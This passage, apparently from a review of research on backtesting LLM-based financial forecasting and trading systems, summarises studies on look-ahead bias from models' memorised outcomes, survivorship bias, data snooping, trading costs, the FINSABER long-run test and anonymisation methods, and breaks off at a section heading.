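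If instructions cannot remove what a model has memorised, a researcher might ask the model which cases it has memorised and drop them from the test. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this idea, along with date instructions and developers' stated cutoffs. The team published its test, FinDendro, on 30 October 2026. It includes Lopez-Lira and Tang, so the work is not fully independent of the GPT-4o study.

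FinDendro contains 2,226 dated facts about the United States from January 1999 to September 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures such as inflation, unemployment and the oil price, 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies, and 333 are decisions by the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to raise, lower or keep its interest rate. Qian and colleagues used the values published at the time, not later revisions. For example, the model has to choose whether inflation in June 2023 was 2.8%, 3.0%, 3.2% or 3.4%. The options are about one typical monthly change apart, so a rough estimate of the level is not enough to pick the right one.

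Qian and colleagues used two controls to prevent a model from scoring well without memory. Many economic figures barely move in a month, so a model could choose the option closest to the previous month's value. That option is correct for 47% of the numerical facts, so they left those facts out of the accuracy score. The Federal Reserve left its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so a model that always answered "unchanged" would usually be right. They calculated accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months and averaged the three, so such a model would score only one third. After these controls, 1,340 facts remain in the score, and guessing would score about 27%.

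They ask the model about each fact with four prompts. The first asks only for the value. The second and third, one worded as recall and the other as prediction, list every value twice, once with a statement that the model knows the answer and once with a statement that it does not. The fourth repeats the prediction wording but tells the model that the date is the end of the preceding month. In the table, a claim of knowledge means that the model chose an option stating that it knows the answer.

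| Model | Correct on the 1,340 facts | Claimed to know, all facts | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

A model's claims about which facts it knows are only partly reliable. GPT-5, for instance, denied knowing Intel's closing price for January 2021, then correctly guessed 55.51. Every model was right more often when it claimed to know a fact, and GPT-5 was right 95% of the time in such cases. But of the facts from the period its training covers, GPT-5 denied knowing 46% and still got 75% of those right, compared with 33% for later facts. A researcher who kept only the facts it denied knowing would keep a great deal of memorised data in the backtest. The two small Qwen models erred the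 other way, claiming to know about 70% of the facts while scoring not far above chance.

Telling the models the date changed how often they presented answers as knowledge but hardly changed their accuracy. For GPT-5, the share of answers presented as knowledge fell from 39% to 1%, while accuracy went from 76% to 75%. For Llama, the share fell from 63% to zero and accuracy stayed at 41%. For DeepSeek, the share rose from 37% to 46%, again with almost no change in accuracy. When a model presents fewer answers as knowledge but stays as accurate, recalled outcomes look like forecasts in a backtest. Given the date, GPT-5 was right on 83% of the facts inside its training period and presented 99% of its answers there as predictions. It was right on 39% of later facts. That is still above chance, perhaps because a model can extrapolate a trend, which the controls only partly prevent.

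Qian and colleagues compared each developer's stated cutoff with a measured one. They set the measured cutoff at the last quarter in which the model's accuracy stayed above the midpoint between chance and its accuracy for 2015–2020.

| Model | Measured end of knowledge | Model's own answer | Developer's stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | July–September 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
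| DeepSeek-V3.2 | July–September 2024 | July 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | January–March 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | April–June 2021 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Stated cutoffs were the least harmful of the three safeguards because they matched the measured date or came later. Starting a test after them would have discarded usable data, up to ten quarters for Llama, but the model would have remembered little of the test period. They are still a weak guarantee, since this evidence covers only three models and DeepSeek publishes no date. The measured date marks where recall has fallen by half, so some memory can remain after it, and a different threshold would move it. For a single backtest, the cautious choice is to start after the later of the two dates.

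### Changing only the date

Each FinDendro question covers one value, whereas economists usually want a forecast based on current data. Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) designed a check for that case in *Fake Date Tests*. Both are economists at the Bank of Russia, writing in their own name.

In one test, researchers gave a model the Federal Reserve's interest rate, GDP growth and inflation, and asked for a forecast one year ahead. They told it to use no knowledge from after a date three years before the forecast. They then repeated the request with the same figures but changed the date to February 2030. If the model follows the instruction, the three figures are its only information about the economic situation in either case, so the two sets of forecasts should look alike. For each of 80 quarterly dates from May 2005 to February 2025, the researchers collected 100 forecasts with the real date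 and 100 with the fake one, and tested whether the two distributions differed by more than chance allows.

All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed for all three variables. The gaps were widest around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. In November 2008, the figures were growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Given the real date, the models treated these figures as the start of a recession in most answers. Given the date 2030, they put more weight on the risk of rising inflation, and their forecasts for all three variables were higher.

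This failure shows that the models did not follow the instruction, but it does not prove that they used the outcome. They might have used events between 2005 and November 2008, which a real forecaster would also have known. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran another version with the forecast date itself as the limit, and the forecasts with real and fake dates differed again. One answer from Qwen3, written as if in August 2008, cited the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009. Such open references to the future were rare in the sample of answers they read, though a model can use an outcome without mentioning it.

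The second version also detects what they call context bias. A model's training text contains much about the mood, policies and news of 2008 that the three figures leave out, but it will contain no such information about the months after the model's release. A backtest can therefore overstate how well a model will forecast in real use, even if the model recalls no outcomes. Web search may supply some of the missing context, but perhaps not all.

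A model's forecasts might also vary with the date for reasons unrelated to memory. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by comparing forecasts for different future dates. Qwen3's growth forecasts did vary with the month, but the gap between real and fake dates remained when the fake date was the same month of 2030. In most cases, forecasts differed much less between future dates than between real and fake ones. A model could still pass the test while misusing later information, if it did so in the same way under both dates.

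### Lookahead propensity

None of these tests shows whether memory improved the forecasts in a particular study. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2025) proposes a statistical test for that. The researcher first gives the model only a company's name, its stock-market code and a date, and asks whether the share price rose or fell that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Before producing each word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the researcher can read these probabilities. Lookahead propensity is the combined probability of "up" and "down". It is near 1 when the model commits to one of those answers and near 0 when it answers "unknown". The question includes no news, so anything above zero must come from training.

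Gao and colleagues' clearest case is Kodak. On 28 July 2020 the company announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs, and its shares rose by as much as 318% the next day. Given only the company and the date, Llama-3.3-70B assigned a probability of about 99.99% to "up". If a backtest shows the model the Kodak headline and records "good news" as a forecast, the result is weak evidence that the model can interpret headlines.

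Gao and colleagues next gave the model 91,357 news headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023 and had it rate each as good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. They then estimated how the next day's return depended on the rating, on lookahead propensity (LAP) and on the two multiplied together:

return = a + b × rating + c × LAP + d × (rating × LAP)

The term *a* absorbs average differences between companies and between days. The important number is the interaction, *d*, which measures whether the ratings predict returns better on the days that the model can recall. A model that only interprets headlines would not be expected to do better on those days. Where the model recalled nothing, a one-step better rating went with a return 0.141 percentage points higher, which is the estimate of *b*. Where it was certain of the outcome, the estimate of *d* added 0.162 points, for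 a total of 0.303, more than twice as much. The estimate of *d* was 3.64 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

A simple model shows why memory produces this pattern, and when it does not. Split a return into a part that the news makes predictable, *m*, and a surprise, *e*. An honest forecast equals *m*. A contaminated one equals *m* + *k* × *e*, where *k* is the share of the surprise that reaches the forecast through memory. If *m* and *e* are unrelated and vary by the same amount, the return rises by (1 + k)/(1 + k²) for each one-point rise in the forecast:

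| Share of the surprise that leaks in (*k*) | Rise in return per point of forecast |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.2 | 1.15 |
| 0.4 | 1.21 |
| 0.7 | 1.14 |
| 1 | 1.00 |

A small leak strengthens the link between forecast and return, which the interaction detects. But with a complete leak the forecast is the return itself, so the link is 1, the same as with no leak. The finance researcher Jingyu He (2026), in *Discussion of A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, used this extreme case to show that the test can miss perfect memory. Gao and colleagues' June 2026 version states the conditions under which the test works and treats it as one-sided, so a positive interaction is evidence of bias but a zero does not rule bias out.

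Jingyu He also objects that the days a model can recall tend to be days of heavy news coverage, involving large companies or crises. Headlines might predict returns better on those days for reasons unrelated to memory. Gao and colleagues reply in part with data from 2024, after Llama's stated cutoff. Lookahead propensity fell almost to zero, which is strong evidence that it comes from training. The interaction was also no longer statistically significant, but this is weaker evidence, because it is hard to test whether propensity matters when it is almost always zero.

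Another reason for caution about Llama is that lookahead propensity records whether the model commits to an answer. FinDendro found that Llama kept claiming knowledge for seven quarters after it stopped being accurate, so some of the answers it commits to may not reflect knowledge. Overall, though, they were informative, since the "up" and "down" answers alone, without any headline, predicted returns on days with above-average propensity but not on other days.

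Memory did not explain all of the model's success. On headlines from 2024, a rating one step better still went with a return 0.436 points higher, about twice the 0.21 points for 2012–2023. Gao and colleagues found a similar result when they used 106,994 earnings calls to predict companies' investment spending. Their forecasts worked better where the model could recall the outcome, by about 12% for a typical difference in propensity, compared with 32% for the headlines. After the cutoff, the forecasts still had some predictive power.

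### How large is the bias?

Look-ahead bias is sometimes small. Didisheim, Fraschini and Somoza (2025), in *AI's predictable memory in financial analysis*, asked models to recall past share returns without any context and estimated how much apparent forecasting skill memory alone could create. They found negligible bias for smaller models and for finer-grained data. A likely reason is that many articles mention how the whole market did in a given year, while few mention one company's return on a particular day. Small models also have fewer parameters to store such details. The GPT-4o results fit this explanation, since the model recalled national statistics best and small companies' share prices worst. Gao and colleagues' figures fit it too. The model they tested answered "unknown" with near certainty for about 42% of company-days and gave a direction with at least 95% confidence for about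 23%.

Small models can also remember the outcomes they are asked to forecast. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) found this in models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, tested on five very large companies. After a correction for memory, the average backtest return fell for four of the five models, and it fell more for the models that had memorised more.

*DatedGPT* (2026) measured the bias more directly by comparing models trained only on earlier text with versions that had also seen later text. In one model with 4 billion parameters, the later text raised the average return of a simulated portfolio from 29.6 to 32.7 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), an increase of about a tenth. In another, fine-tuned version, the return rose from 5.9 to 9.7 basis points, an increase of nearly two thirds. The bias can therefore inflate a weak strategy's return by a much larger proportion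 than a strong one's.

This reassurance applies least to the models investors are most likely to use. In FinDendro, accuracy rose from 36% for the smallest model to 76% for GPT-5. GPT-5 also chose the right month-end share price 59% of the time, though it reported knowing the price only 5% of the time.

Developers have since replaced most of the models in these studies. The Llama 3 series replaced Llama 2, GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, Qwen3.5 replaced Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.2 replaced V3.1, and OpenAI has released several stronger models since GPT-5. The non-identification argument applies to any model trained on the outcomes, however capable it is, but the percentages may differ for newer models. A newer model may recall more than GPT-5 did, and its claims about its own knowledge may be more or less accurate. Researchers can test newer models on FinDendro, whose facts run to September 2026 and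 whose 8,904 prompts take little compute because each needs only a one-letter reply.

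## Do published trading gains survive longer and broader tests?

A backtest can exaggerate a trading system's skill even when the model has memorized nothing about the period. The researcher may test only companies that went on to prosper, report the best of many attempts, leave out trading costs, or choose a few months that happened to suit the system. Researchers have begun to check how much of the published gains remains after correcting for these faults.

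### Choosing companies with hindsight

Survivorship bias arises when a test leaves out companies that failed. Suppose an index contains 100 companies. Over the test period, 95 of them return 10% on average and the other five lose 80%. The average return is

0.95 × 10% − 0.05 × 80% = 5.5%

A researcher who downloads prices only for companies still listed today gets the 95 survivors and an average of 10%. Any strategy looks better on those data because it cannot lose money by holding a company that is about to collapse.

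Choosing stocks with hindsight can inflate returns substantially even without bankruptcies. A fund that tracks the S&P 500 returned 17.2% in 2020. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, calculated that equal investments in 56 companies that are large today would have returned 40.1% that year. Nobody could have made that list at the start of 2020, because it depends on which companies stayed large afterwards.

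A seemingly neutral rule can also introduce hindsight. FinCon, a trading system from 2024, considered only companies with more than 800 news articles across its training and test periods combined. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, point out that this rule uses information from the test period. Some companies fail without much news coverage, so such a rule probably favours companies that survived, though nobody has estimated its effect on FinCon's returns.

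The remedy is to test on the companies that were in the index on each past date, and to keep a failing company in the test until it leaves the market. In Xia and colleagues' survey, 48 of 80 studies describe some control of this kind. Xu and colleagues applied a stricter standard to a smaller sample and found no backtest that reconstructed past index membership or explained how it handled companies that left.

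### Reporting the best of many attempts

Data snooping means trying many strategies on the same data and reporting the ones that worked. Researchers often accept a result at the 5% level, which a worthless strategy would pass one time in 20. If a researcher tests 20 independent worthless strategies, the chance that none of them passes is 0.95^20, or 36%, so the chance of at least one apparent success is 64%. A reader who sees only the reported strategy cannot know that the other 19 were tested.

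A system built on a language model has many settings to vary. In an example from Xu and colleagues, four prompts and three memory settings make 12 versions. Because a language model's output varies from run to run, a team might run each version five times, which gives 60 results. If every version were worthless and the results were independent, a team that tested the 12 averages would have a 46% chance of at least one apparent success, and a team that tested all 60 runs would have a 95% chance. The real chances are lower because versions of one system tend to make similar trades.

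FinMem, a 2023 trading system that stores past trades and news in a layered memory, has an adjustable risk level. Its developers chose the level that earned the highest return in the test period. They ran the system five times and reported a significance test, but neither corrects for that choice.

### The deflated Sharpe ratio

The standard correction is the deflated Sharpe ratio, which David Bailey and Marcos López de Prado introduced in 2014. It first estimates the Sharpe ratio that the luckiest of *N* worthless strategies would reach:

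SR₀ = s × [(1 − γ) × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Φ⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))]

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across the strategies tried, Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, γ is about 0.577 and *e* is about 2.718. For 20 strategies, the part in brackets is about 1.9. A yearly Sharpe ratio measured over *T* years has a standard error of roughly 1/√T, so for worthless strategies *s* is about 1 in a one-year test. The luckiest of 20 would score about 2.7 in a six-month test, 1.9 in a one-year test and 0.6 in a ten-year test.

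The second step turns the gap between the observed ratio and this benchmark into a score between 0 and 1:

DSR = Φ[(SR − SR₀) × √(n − 1) / √(1 − skew × SR + (kurt − 1)/4 × SR²)]

In this formula, SR and SR₀ are daily figures and *n* is the number of daily returns. Skew is negative for strategies that combine many small gains with rare large losses. Kurt is 3 for a normal distribution and higher when extreme returns are common. Negative skew and high kurt both lower the score of a strategy like Lo's fund that sold put options, if the test included some of the large losses.

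A strategy with a yearly Sharpe ratio of 2.5 over 252 trading days and normally distributed returns scores 0.99 if it was the only one tried. If it was the best of 20, it scores 0.72, well below the usual threshold of 0.95.

Knowing *N* is the hard part, because a team has to log every version it tried, including those it abandoned, and estimate how many were independent. Xu and colleagues found no study in their sample that corrected for multiple attempts, and readers cannot calculate a correction afterwards from published averages. A separate survey, *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), notes that the studies it covers do not report the deflated Sharpe ratio either.

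### Costs

An investor keeps the gross return minus the costs of trading and running the model. Xu and colleagues report a rerun of TradingAgents, a system in which several agents play roles such as analyst and risk manager. Across five shares over one year, its Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them.

Assumptions about how orders are carried out can also change which system looks best. *How Execution Assumptions Change Short-Horizon Sharpe Rankings* (Xue, 2026) tested twelve strategies on the same simulated prices. Five used language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and seven were simple rules or standard methods. In one setting, every order went through immediately and in full, while in another, orders took effect one step later, sometimes only in part, and moved the price.

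In calm markets, the two settings ranked the strategies by Sharpe ratio in similar order, with an agreement of 0.82 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relation). In volatile markets, agreement fell to 0.21. A DeepSeek model rose from ninth to second, and a rule that spreads risk evenly across assets fell from first to sixth. Both figures are uncertain because the experiment had only two assets and 12 decisions per run. In a version with ten assets, agreement in volatile markets was 0.85, so such assumptions may matter most in short, narrow tests.

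### Short windows

Most published tests are short and narrow. Of the ten studies in Xu and colleagues' sample that used real prices and gave full dates, eight ran no continuous test as long as a year. FinMem's developers tested it on five shares for six months, and TradingAgents' developers tested their system on three shares for three months.

A slightly longer test window can reverse a result. FinMem's published return on Microsoft shares was 23.3% for a window ending in April 2023, but −22.0% for one ending two months later, while holding the shares returned 32.6%. The −22.0% figure comes from the FinCon paper, which tested FinMem as a competitor, so the window may not be the only difference. Chance also has a large effect. Wang ran the same models repeatedly over the same period, changing only the random seed, which sets the random choices in a run. Two such runs ended 5.2 percentage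 points apart on average, compared with a gap of 8.7 points between the best and worst of six models in 2026.

### FINSABER

Li, Kim and colleagues (2026) built a backtest called FINSABER to reduce these faults. They describe it in *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?*, presented at the data-mining conference KDD in August 2026. FINSABER contains share prices, news and company filings from 2000 to 2024, including prices for former S&P 500 members that have since left the stock exchange. They tested FinMem and FinAgent, which both decide each day whether to buy, sell or hold a share. FinAgent, a 2024 system, also reads price charts.

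Li and colleagues first used two OpenAI models from 2024 to repeat FinMem's published test, which covered 6 October 2022 to 10 April 2023. The table gives the Sharpe ratios.

| Share | Buy-and-hold | FinMem, published | FinMem rerun, GPT-4o mini | FinMem rerun, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla | −0.34 | 2.68 | 0.93 | 0.40 |
| Netflix | 1.33 | 2.02 | 1.70 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | −0.46 | 0.23 | 0.30 | −0.97 |
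| Microsoft | 0.97 | 1.44 | −0.55 | 0.79 |

Seven of the eight reruns scored below the published figure, and four of the eight beat buy-and-hold. The lower scores have several possible causes. The original study predates both GPT-4o models, and Li and colleagues had to supply their own commission and risk-free rate because earlier studies left out such details. Luck may also have played a part, since the best of 20 worthless strategies would score about 2.68 in a six-month test.

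They then extended the test on the same four shares to 2004–2024, or as far back as each share had prices. FinMem matched buy-and-hold on Tesla, with a Sharpe ratio of 0.64 against 0.63, and fell well behind on Netflix, with 0.29 against 0.62. These four companies are famous because they succeeded, so the longer test still has survivorship bias.

The main experiment removes that problem. Each year, fixed rules pick shares from companies in the S&P 500 at the time. One rule picks five at random, and another picks those whose prices have recently risen most (momentum). Each strategy then trades every chosen share separately for a year, with up to two earlier years of data to learn from. The test window then moves forward a year, and the results are averages over all windows. Over the whole period, the random rule chose 91 different shares and the momentum rule 84. ARIMA, in the table, is a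 standard statistical method that forecasts a price from its recent changes.

| Strategy | Sharpe ratio, random shares | Yearly return, random shares | Maximum drawdown, random shares | Sharpe ratio, momentum shares | Yearly return, momentum shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.32 | 6.7% | 35% | 0.38 | 9.9% |
| ARIMA | 0.26 | 6.9% | 22% | 0.54 | 13.3% |
| FinAgent | 0.09 | 4.5% | 28% | 0.10 | 14.0% |
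| FinMem | −0.25 | −0.1% | 24% | 0.03 | 3.6% |

Neither language-model system matched buy-and-hold on the Sharpe ratio. FinAgent had the highest return on momentum shares, but its results varied so much that its Sharpe ratio was low. Li and colleagues estimated its alpha on those shares, the part of the return that exposure to the market does not explain, at 6.6% a year. The p-value was 0.35, so chance could easily have produced this result. FinMem traded far more often, and its commissions were five to nine times FinAgent's relative to its size. The language models had smaller maximum drawdowns than buy-and-hold on random shares, although ARIMA's was smaller still.

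### Rising and falling markets

Li and colleagues then sorted the results by market regime, classing a calendar year as bull if the S&P 500 rose by at least 20%, bear if it fell by at least 20%, and sideways otherwise.

| Strategy | Average Sharpe ratio, bull years | Average Sharpe ratio, bear years |
|---|---|---|
| Buy-and-hold | 0.61 | −0.28 |
| FinAgent | 0.12 | −0.38 |
| FinMem | −0.19 | −0.97 |

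They conclude that the language models were too cautious in rising markets and too aggressive in falling ones. In their figures, both systems trailed buy-and-hold in each market regime. They also write that FinAgent halved buy-and-hold's shortfall in bear years, but FinAgent's −0.38 is worse than buy-and-hold's −0.28.

The Sharpe ratio is a poor measure of caution because it hardly changes when an investor moves some money from shares to cash. If a share returns 20% with a standard deviation of 20%, and the risk-free rate is 3%, its Sharpe ratio is 0.85. An investor who keeps half the money in cash at 3% earns 11.5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and the ratio is still 0.85. If the cash earns nothing, the ratio falls to 0.70. Caution alone cannot explain FinMem's Sharpe ratio of −0.19 in bull years, which suggests that it also held shares at the wrong times or lost money through frequent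 trading.

Beta, which measures how strongly a portfolio moves with the market, is better evidence of caution. A portfolio with a beta of 1 moves in step with the market. On momentum shares, FinAgent's beta was 0.76 and FinMem's was 0.52. FinAgent made no trades in some bull years.

The finding that the systems take too much risk in falling markets rests on one crisis. In 2008, FinMem's drawdown on shares of the tractor maker Deere approached 75%, against about 50% for the index. The data include no other bear year, since the index fell by slightly less than the required 20% in 2022.

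### What FINSABER leaves untreated

FINSABER covers two systems, and Li and colleagues ran the long tests with GPT-4o mini, a small 2024 model that OpenAI has since replaced. The systems could not sell short, so the best they could do in a falling market was hold cash. They also traded each share separately instead of spreading money across a portfolio.

GPT-4o mini's training text covers most of the test period, so the model may have memorised what happened. Li and colleagues argue that this would favour the language models, which lost anyway. Their argument is convincing for the overall result, because recalling what happened next should rarely lower a return. It is weaker for the differences between regimes, since a model may remember some years much better than others.

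Kong and colleagues propose a broader standard in their review. They name five biases and ask researchers to treat each as a pass-or-fail requirement before claiming that a system is ready for real use. None of the five was mentioned in more than 28% of the 164 papers they examined.

| Bias | Meaning | Treatment in FINSABER |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ahead | Using information from after the decision date | Dated inputs, but no control for the model's memory |
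| Survivorship | Testing only companies that lasted | Past index members, including later failures |
| Narrative | Turning conflicting evidence into a convincing story | None |
| Objective | Giving confident answers because training rewards confidence over admitting doubt | None |
| Cost | Ignoring trading costs, computing costs and delays | Commissions deducted, computing costs only reported |

Correcting for memory and the remaining costs would probably lower the language models' scores further, which strengthens FINSABER's negative result. Computing for FinAgent's backtest on low-volatility shares cost $198, or roughly $10 for each simulated year. That would take about 1% a year from a $1,000 account but only about 0.01% from one of $100,000.

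Li and colleagues did not address narrative and objective biases. They did not check whether the systems' stated reasons matched the evidence or whether the systems' confidence matched their accuracy, so their results cannot show whether overconfidence made FinMem trade so often.

Kong and colleagues' list does not include data snooping, which FINSABER addresses by using many test windows and fixed rules for choosing shares. Li and colleagues did not calculate a deflated Sharpe ratio, but that correction matters less here because it guards against selecting a strategy that won by luck, and they reported that the systems lost.

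### Newer models

Wang's November 2026 study used six more recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each model managed $100,000 across the 56 large companies, could hold at most ten shares at once and paid realistic trading costs. Every fifth trading day, it received prices, news and a label for the state of the market. Names and dates were removed in half of the planned runs, and the table shows these runs.

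| Period | S&P 500 fund | Models' average returns, lowest to highest | Average share of money in stocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to November 2026 | +12.1% | −0.6% to +8.1% | 57% |
| 2022 | −18.6% | −8.4% to +1.4% | 44% |
| 2020 | +17.2% | +0.9% to +25.4% | 49% |

The 2026 results are consistent with FINSABER's finding that language models are too cautious in rising markets. The 2022 results do not show the excessive risk-taking that FINSABER found in falling markets. Every model lost less than the index on average, mostly because it held fewer shares. Differences in design could explain the disagreement, since Wang's models managed a portfolio and received a warning label in bad markets, and all six had training data from after 2022.

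Holding cash helped less in 2020 because the models moved their money at the wrong times. When the market peaked on 19 February, they had an average of 69% of their money in shares. By 23 March, when the market bottomed out, they had cut that to 14%. Most of the recovery was over by the end of June, but they still had only 42% in shares. A simple rule that followed price trends returned 67.4% that year, partly because the list of companies favoured any strategy that kept shares that had risen.

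In 91 runs, including those with real names, Wang found no statistically significant alpha after adjusting for exposure to the market and to three common investment styles. A single run could easily miss a real advantage, because its alpha has a standard error of about 7 percentage points a year. The average over all runs is more precise, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Wang also replaced the share in each trade with a random one from the same industry on the same day. Compared with these random picks, the models' choices ranked at the 54th percentile on average, where 50 means no skill. None of the six models was among the largest on the market, so a stronger one might choose better.

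## Can a test on past data be repaired?

Correcting a backtest for failed companies, trading costs and repeated attempts does not remove the past outcomes from the model's parameters. Because live tests are slow, some researchers have kept the historical prices and news and tried to stop the model from using what it remembers about them.

### Hiding names and dates

The easiest method is anonymisation, which means removing from the input anything that identifies the company or the date. A model that has memorised Tesla's huge gains in 2020 cannot use them if it cannot identify a headline as being about Tesla in 2020.

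Glasserman and Lin (2023) tried this with GPT-3.5, an early ChatGPT model whose training data end in September 2021, in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*. The model rated news headlines as good or bad for a company's share price. A simulated portfolio bought the shares with good news, sold short those with bad news, and closed each position within about a day. Glasserman and Lin then replaced the names of the company and its best-known products with "Blahblahblah" and ran the test again. The table gives average daily returns in basis points, before trading costs.

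| Headlines | Period | Real names | Hidden names |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the web, companies of all sizes | January 2015 to September 2021 (in training period) | 25.1 | 31.0 |
| From the web, companies of all sizes | October 2021 to December 2022 (after cutoff) | 16.3 | 11.1 |
| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | January 2015 to September 2021 (in training period) | 10.7 | 13.8 |
| Thomson Reuters, S&P 500 companies | October 2021 to December 2022 (after cutoff) | 6.1 | 12.2 |

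If memory had inflated the returns, using the real names should have produced higher returns in the training period. It produced lower returns with both sets of headlines. The Thomson Reuters gap in that period is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.017), but the other three differences could be.

Glasserman and Lin blame a distraction effect: the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of a headline. When GPT-3.5 read that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, it rated the news as bad for Allergan, but it rated the same news as good when Allergan's name was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6% at once, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. If the model was drawing on the collapse, a one-day trade based on its rating lost money because the model remembered a later event. This suggests that memory does not always favour language models, although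 Li and colleagues assumed that it would in FINSABER.

Deleting a company's name may not be enough, since a headline about a new iPhone still identifies Apple. Engelberg and colleagues use a stricter procedure called entity neutering. One language model masks identifying words and rewrites the text, another tries to name the company, and the two steps repeat until the second model fails. They applied it to more than 500,000 financial news articles, according to the Universidad de Chile's abstract for a talk by co-author William Mullins. ChatGPT and other models then named the company no more often than chance. When the company could not be identified, ratings of the original and rewritten text agreed more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. Engelberg and colleagues treat the remaining difference as an upper limit on look-ahead bias.

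Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, dispute that reading because anonymizing a text also removes information that a forecaster could legitimately use. For example, an announcement of 10,000 layoffs suggests deepening trouble at a struggling retailer, but may suggest careful management of costs at a profitable technology company. Without the company's name and the number of layoffs, the two announcements look the same.

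To measure the loss, Wu and colleagues used earnings calls from after GPT-4o mini's knowledge cutoff, so its memory of outcomes was unlikely to affect the results. The model estimated how likely S&P was to downgrade each company's credit rating within a year, making separate estimates from the original transcript and two anonymised versions, one of which used the neutering procedure. Estimates from the anonymised versions predicted downgrades less well and did not significantly improve a forecast that already used the original estimate. Keeping the numbers and dates, or the names of companies and executives, recovered more of the lost accuracy than keeping place names. Roughly 59% of the loss came from cases where the model cited the same passage but judged the risk differently, and the rest came from missing or different evidence.

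The gap between the two scores therefore has at least three parts:

score with names − score without names = memory removed + information lost − distraction removed

The gap is an upper limit on memory only if the effect of losing information is at least as large as the effect of removing distraction. In Glasserman and Lin's training period, the gap was −5.9 basis points for the web headlines and −3.1 for Thomson Reuters, and a negative number cannot be an upper limit on a bias that raises returns. Data from after the cutoff help because memory has no effect there, so the gap reflects only the other two effects. Those effects may also depend on the method. Glasserman and Lin hid only names and products, whereas Wu and colleagues' procedures also hid numbers, which may be why one team found a gain and the other a loss.

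Anonymisation can also fail to hide a company's identity. GPT-4o, for example, recognised large companies from anonymised earnings calls. In such cases, anonymisation could remove useful information without removing the bias.

### A disguised stock market

Prices are easier to disguise than text because they don't describe a company's products. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, built a trading test on the CSI 300, an index of 300 large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. The models received only prices, trading volumes and measures calculated from them. The test replaced each company's name with a label such as "asset_0006" and each date with a day number. When a model requested data, software converted the labels and day numbers to real names and dates, then converted them back in the results, so the model never saw the real ones. The labels changed between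 runs.

Zhu and colleagues checked the disguise by asking ten models to identify the company and the date in 200 cases. The best model included the right company among five guesses 10.2% of the time, compared with about 1.7% for five random guesses among 300 companies, so the disguise was not perfect. However, no model got both the company and the approximate date right in more than 1.5% of cases, and recalling a particular price movement usually requires knowing both.

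They also compared real and hidden identities using Step-3.5-Flash, a model from the Chinese company StepFun. With real stock codes, the model justified buying Kweichow Moutai by calling it the "liquor leader", although nothing in the input described the company's business. With hidden codes, it cited only recent returns and volatility. When given stock codes but no prices, it traded if the codes were real and held cash if they were hidden. When it could look up prices, hiding the identities hardly changed its results. Across ten windows of about two months, its median return was −2.1% with real identities and −1.8% with hidden ones. Memory clearly influenced this model's explanations, but there was no sign that it improved the trades.

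Ten models then traded from January 2024 to 10 April 2026 with all identities hidden. The index rose 36.9%, and five of the ten models beat it. Zhu and colleagues split each model's gains into three parts: the general return on shares in the index (market), the return from favouring types of share that did well, such as recent winners (style), and the remainder (stock picking). The table shows five of the models. The total return is the median of several runs and the other columns are averages, so the parts do not add up exactly to the total.

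| Model | Total return | Market | Style | Stock picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +85.3% | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | +61.3% | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +58.8% | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +8.3% | +38.3% | +23.6% | −38.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | −24.2% | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% |

Nine of the ten models lost money on stock picking, and Claude Opus 4.7 roughly broke even. GPT-5.5 beat the index by 24 points even though its choices within each type of share were poor. Its result might have been very different if volatile recent winners had done badly over those two years. Zhu and colleagues also tested eighteen conventional machine-learning models trained on earlier price data. The best returned 86.6% with a maximum drawdown of 7%, compared with 24% for Qwen3.6-Plus.

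Most of Zhu's team works at StepFun, but StepFun's model came sixth of the ten, so there is no sign that the test favoured it. The bigger limitation is that the models saw no news or filings. The disguise worked only because Zhu and colleagues left out such text, and reading text is a language model's main advantage over a statistical one. The result is good evidence that these models cannot pick shares from price patterns, but only weak evidence of what they could do with annual reports.

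### Models trained only on old text

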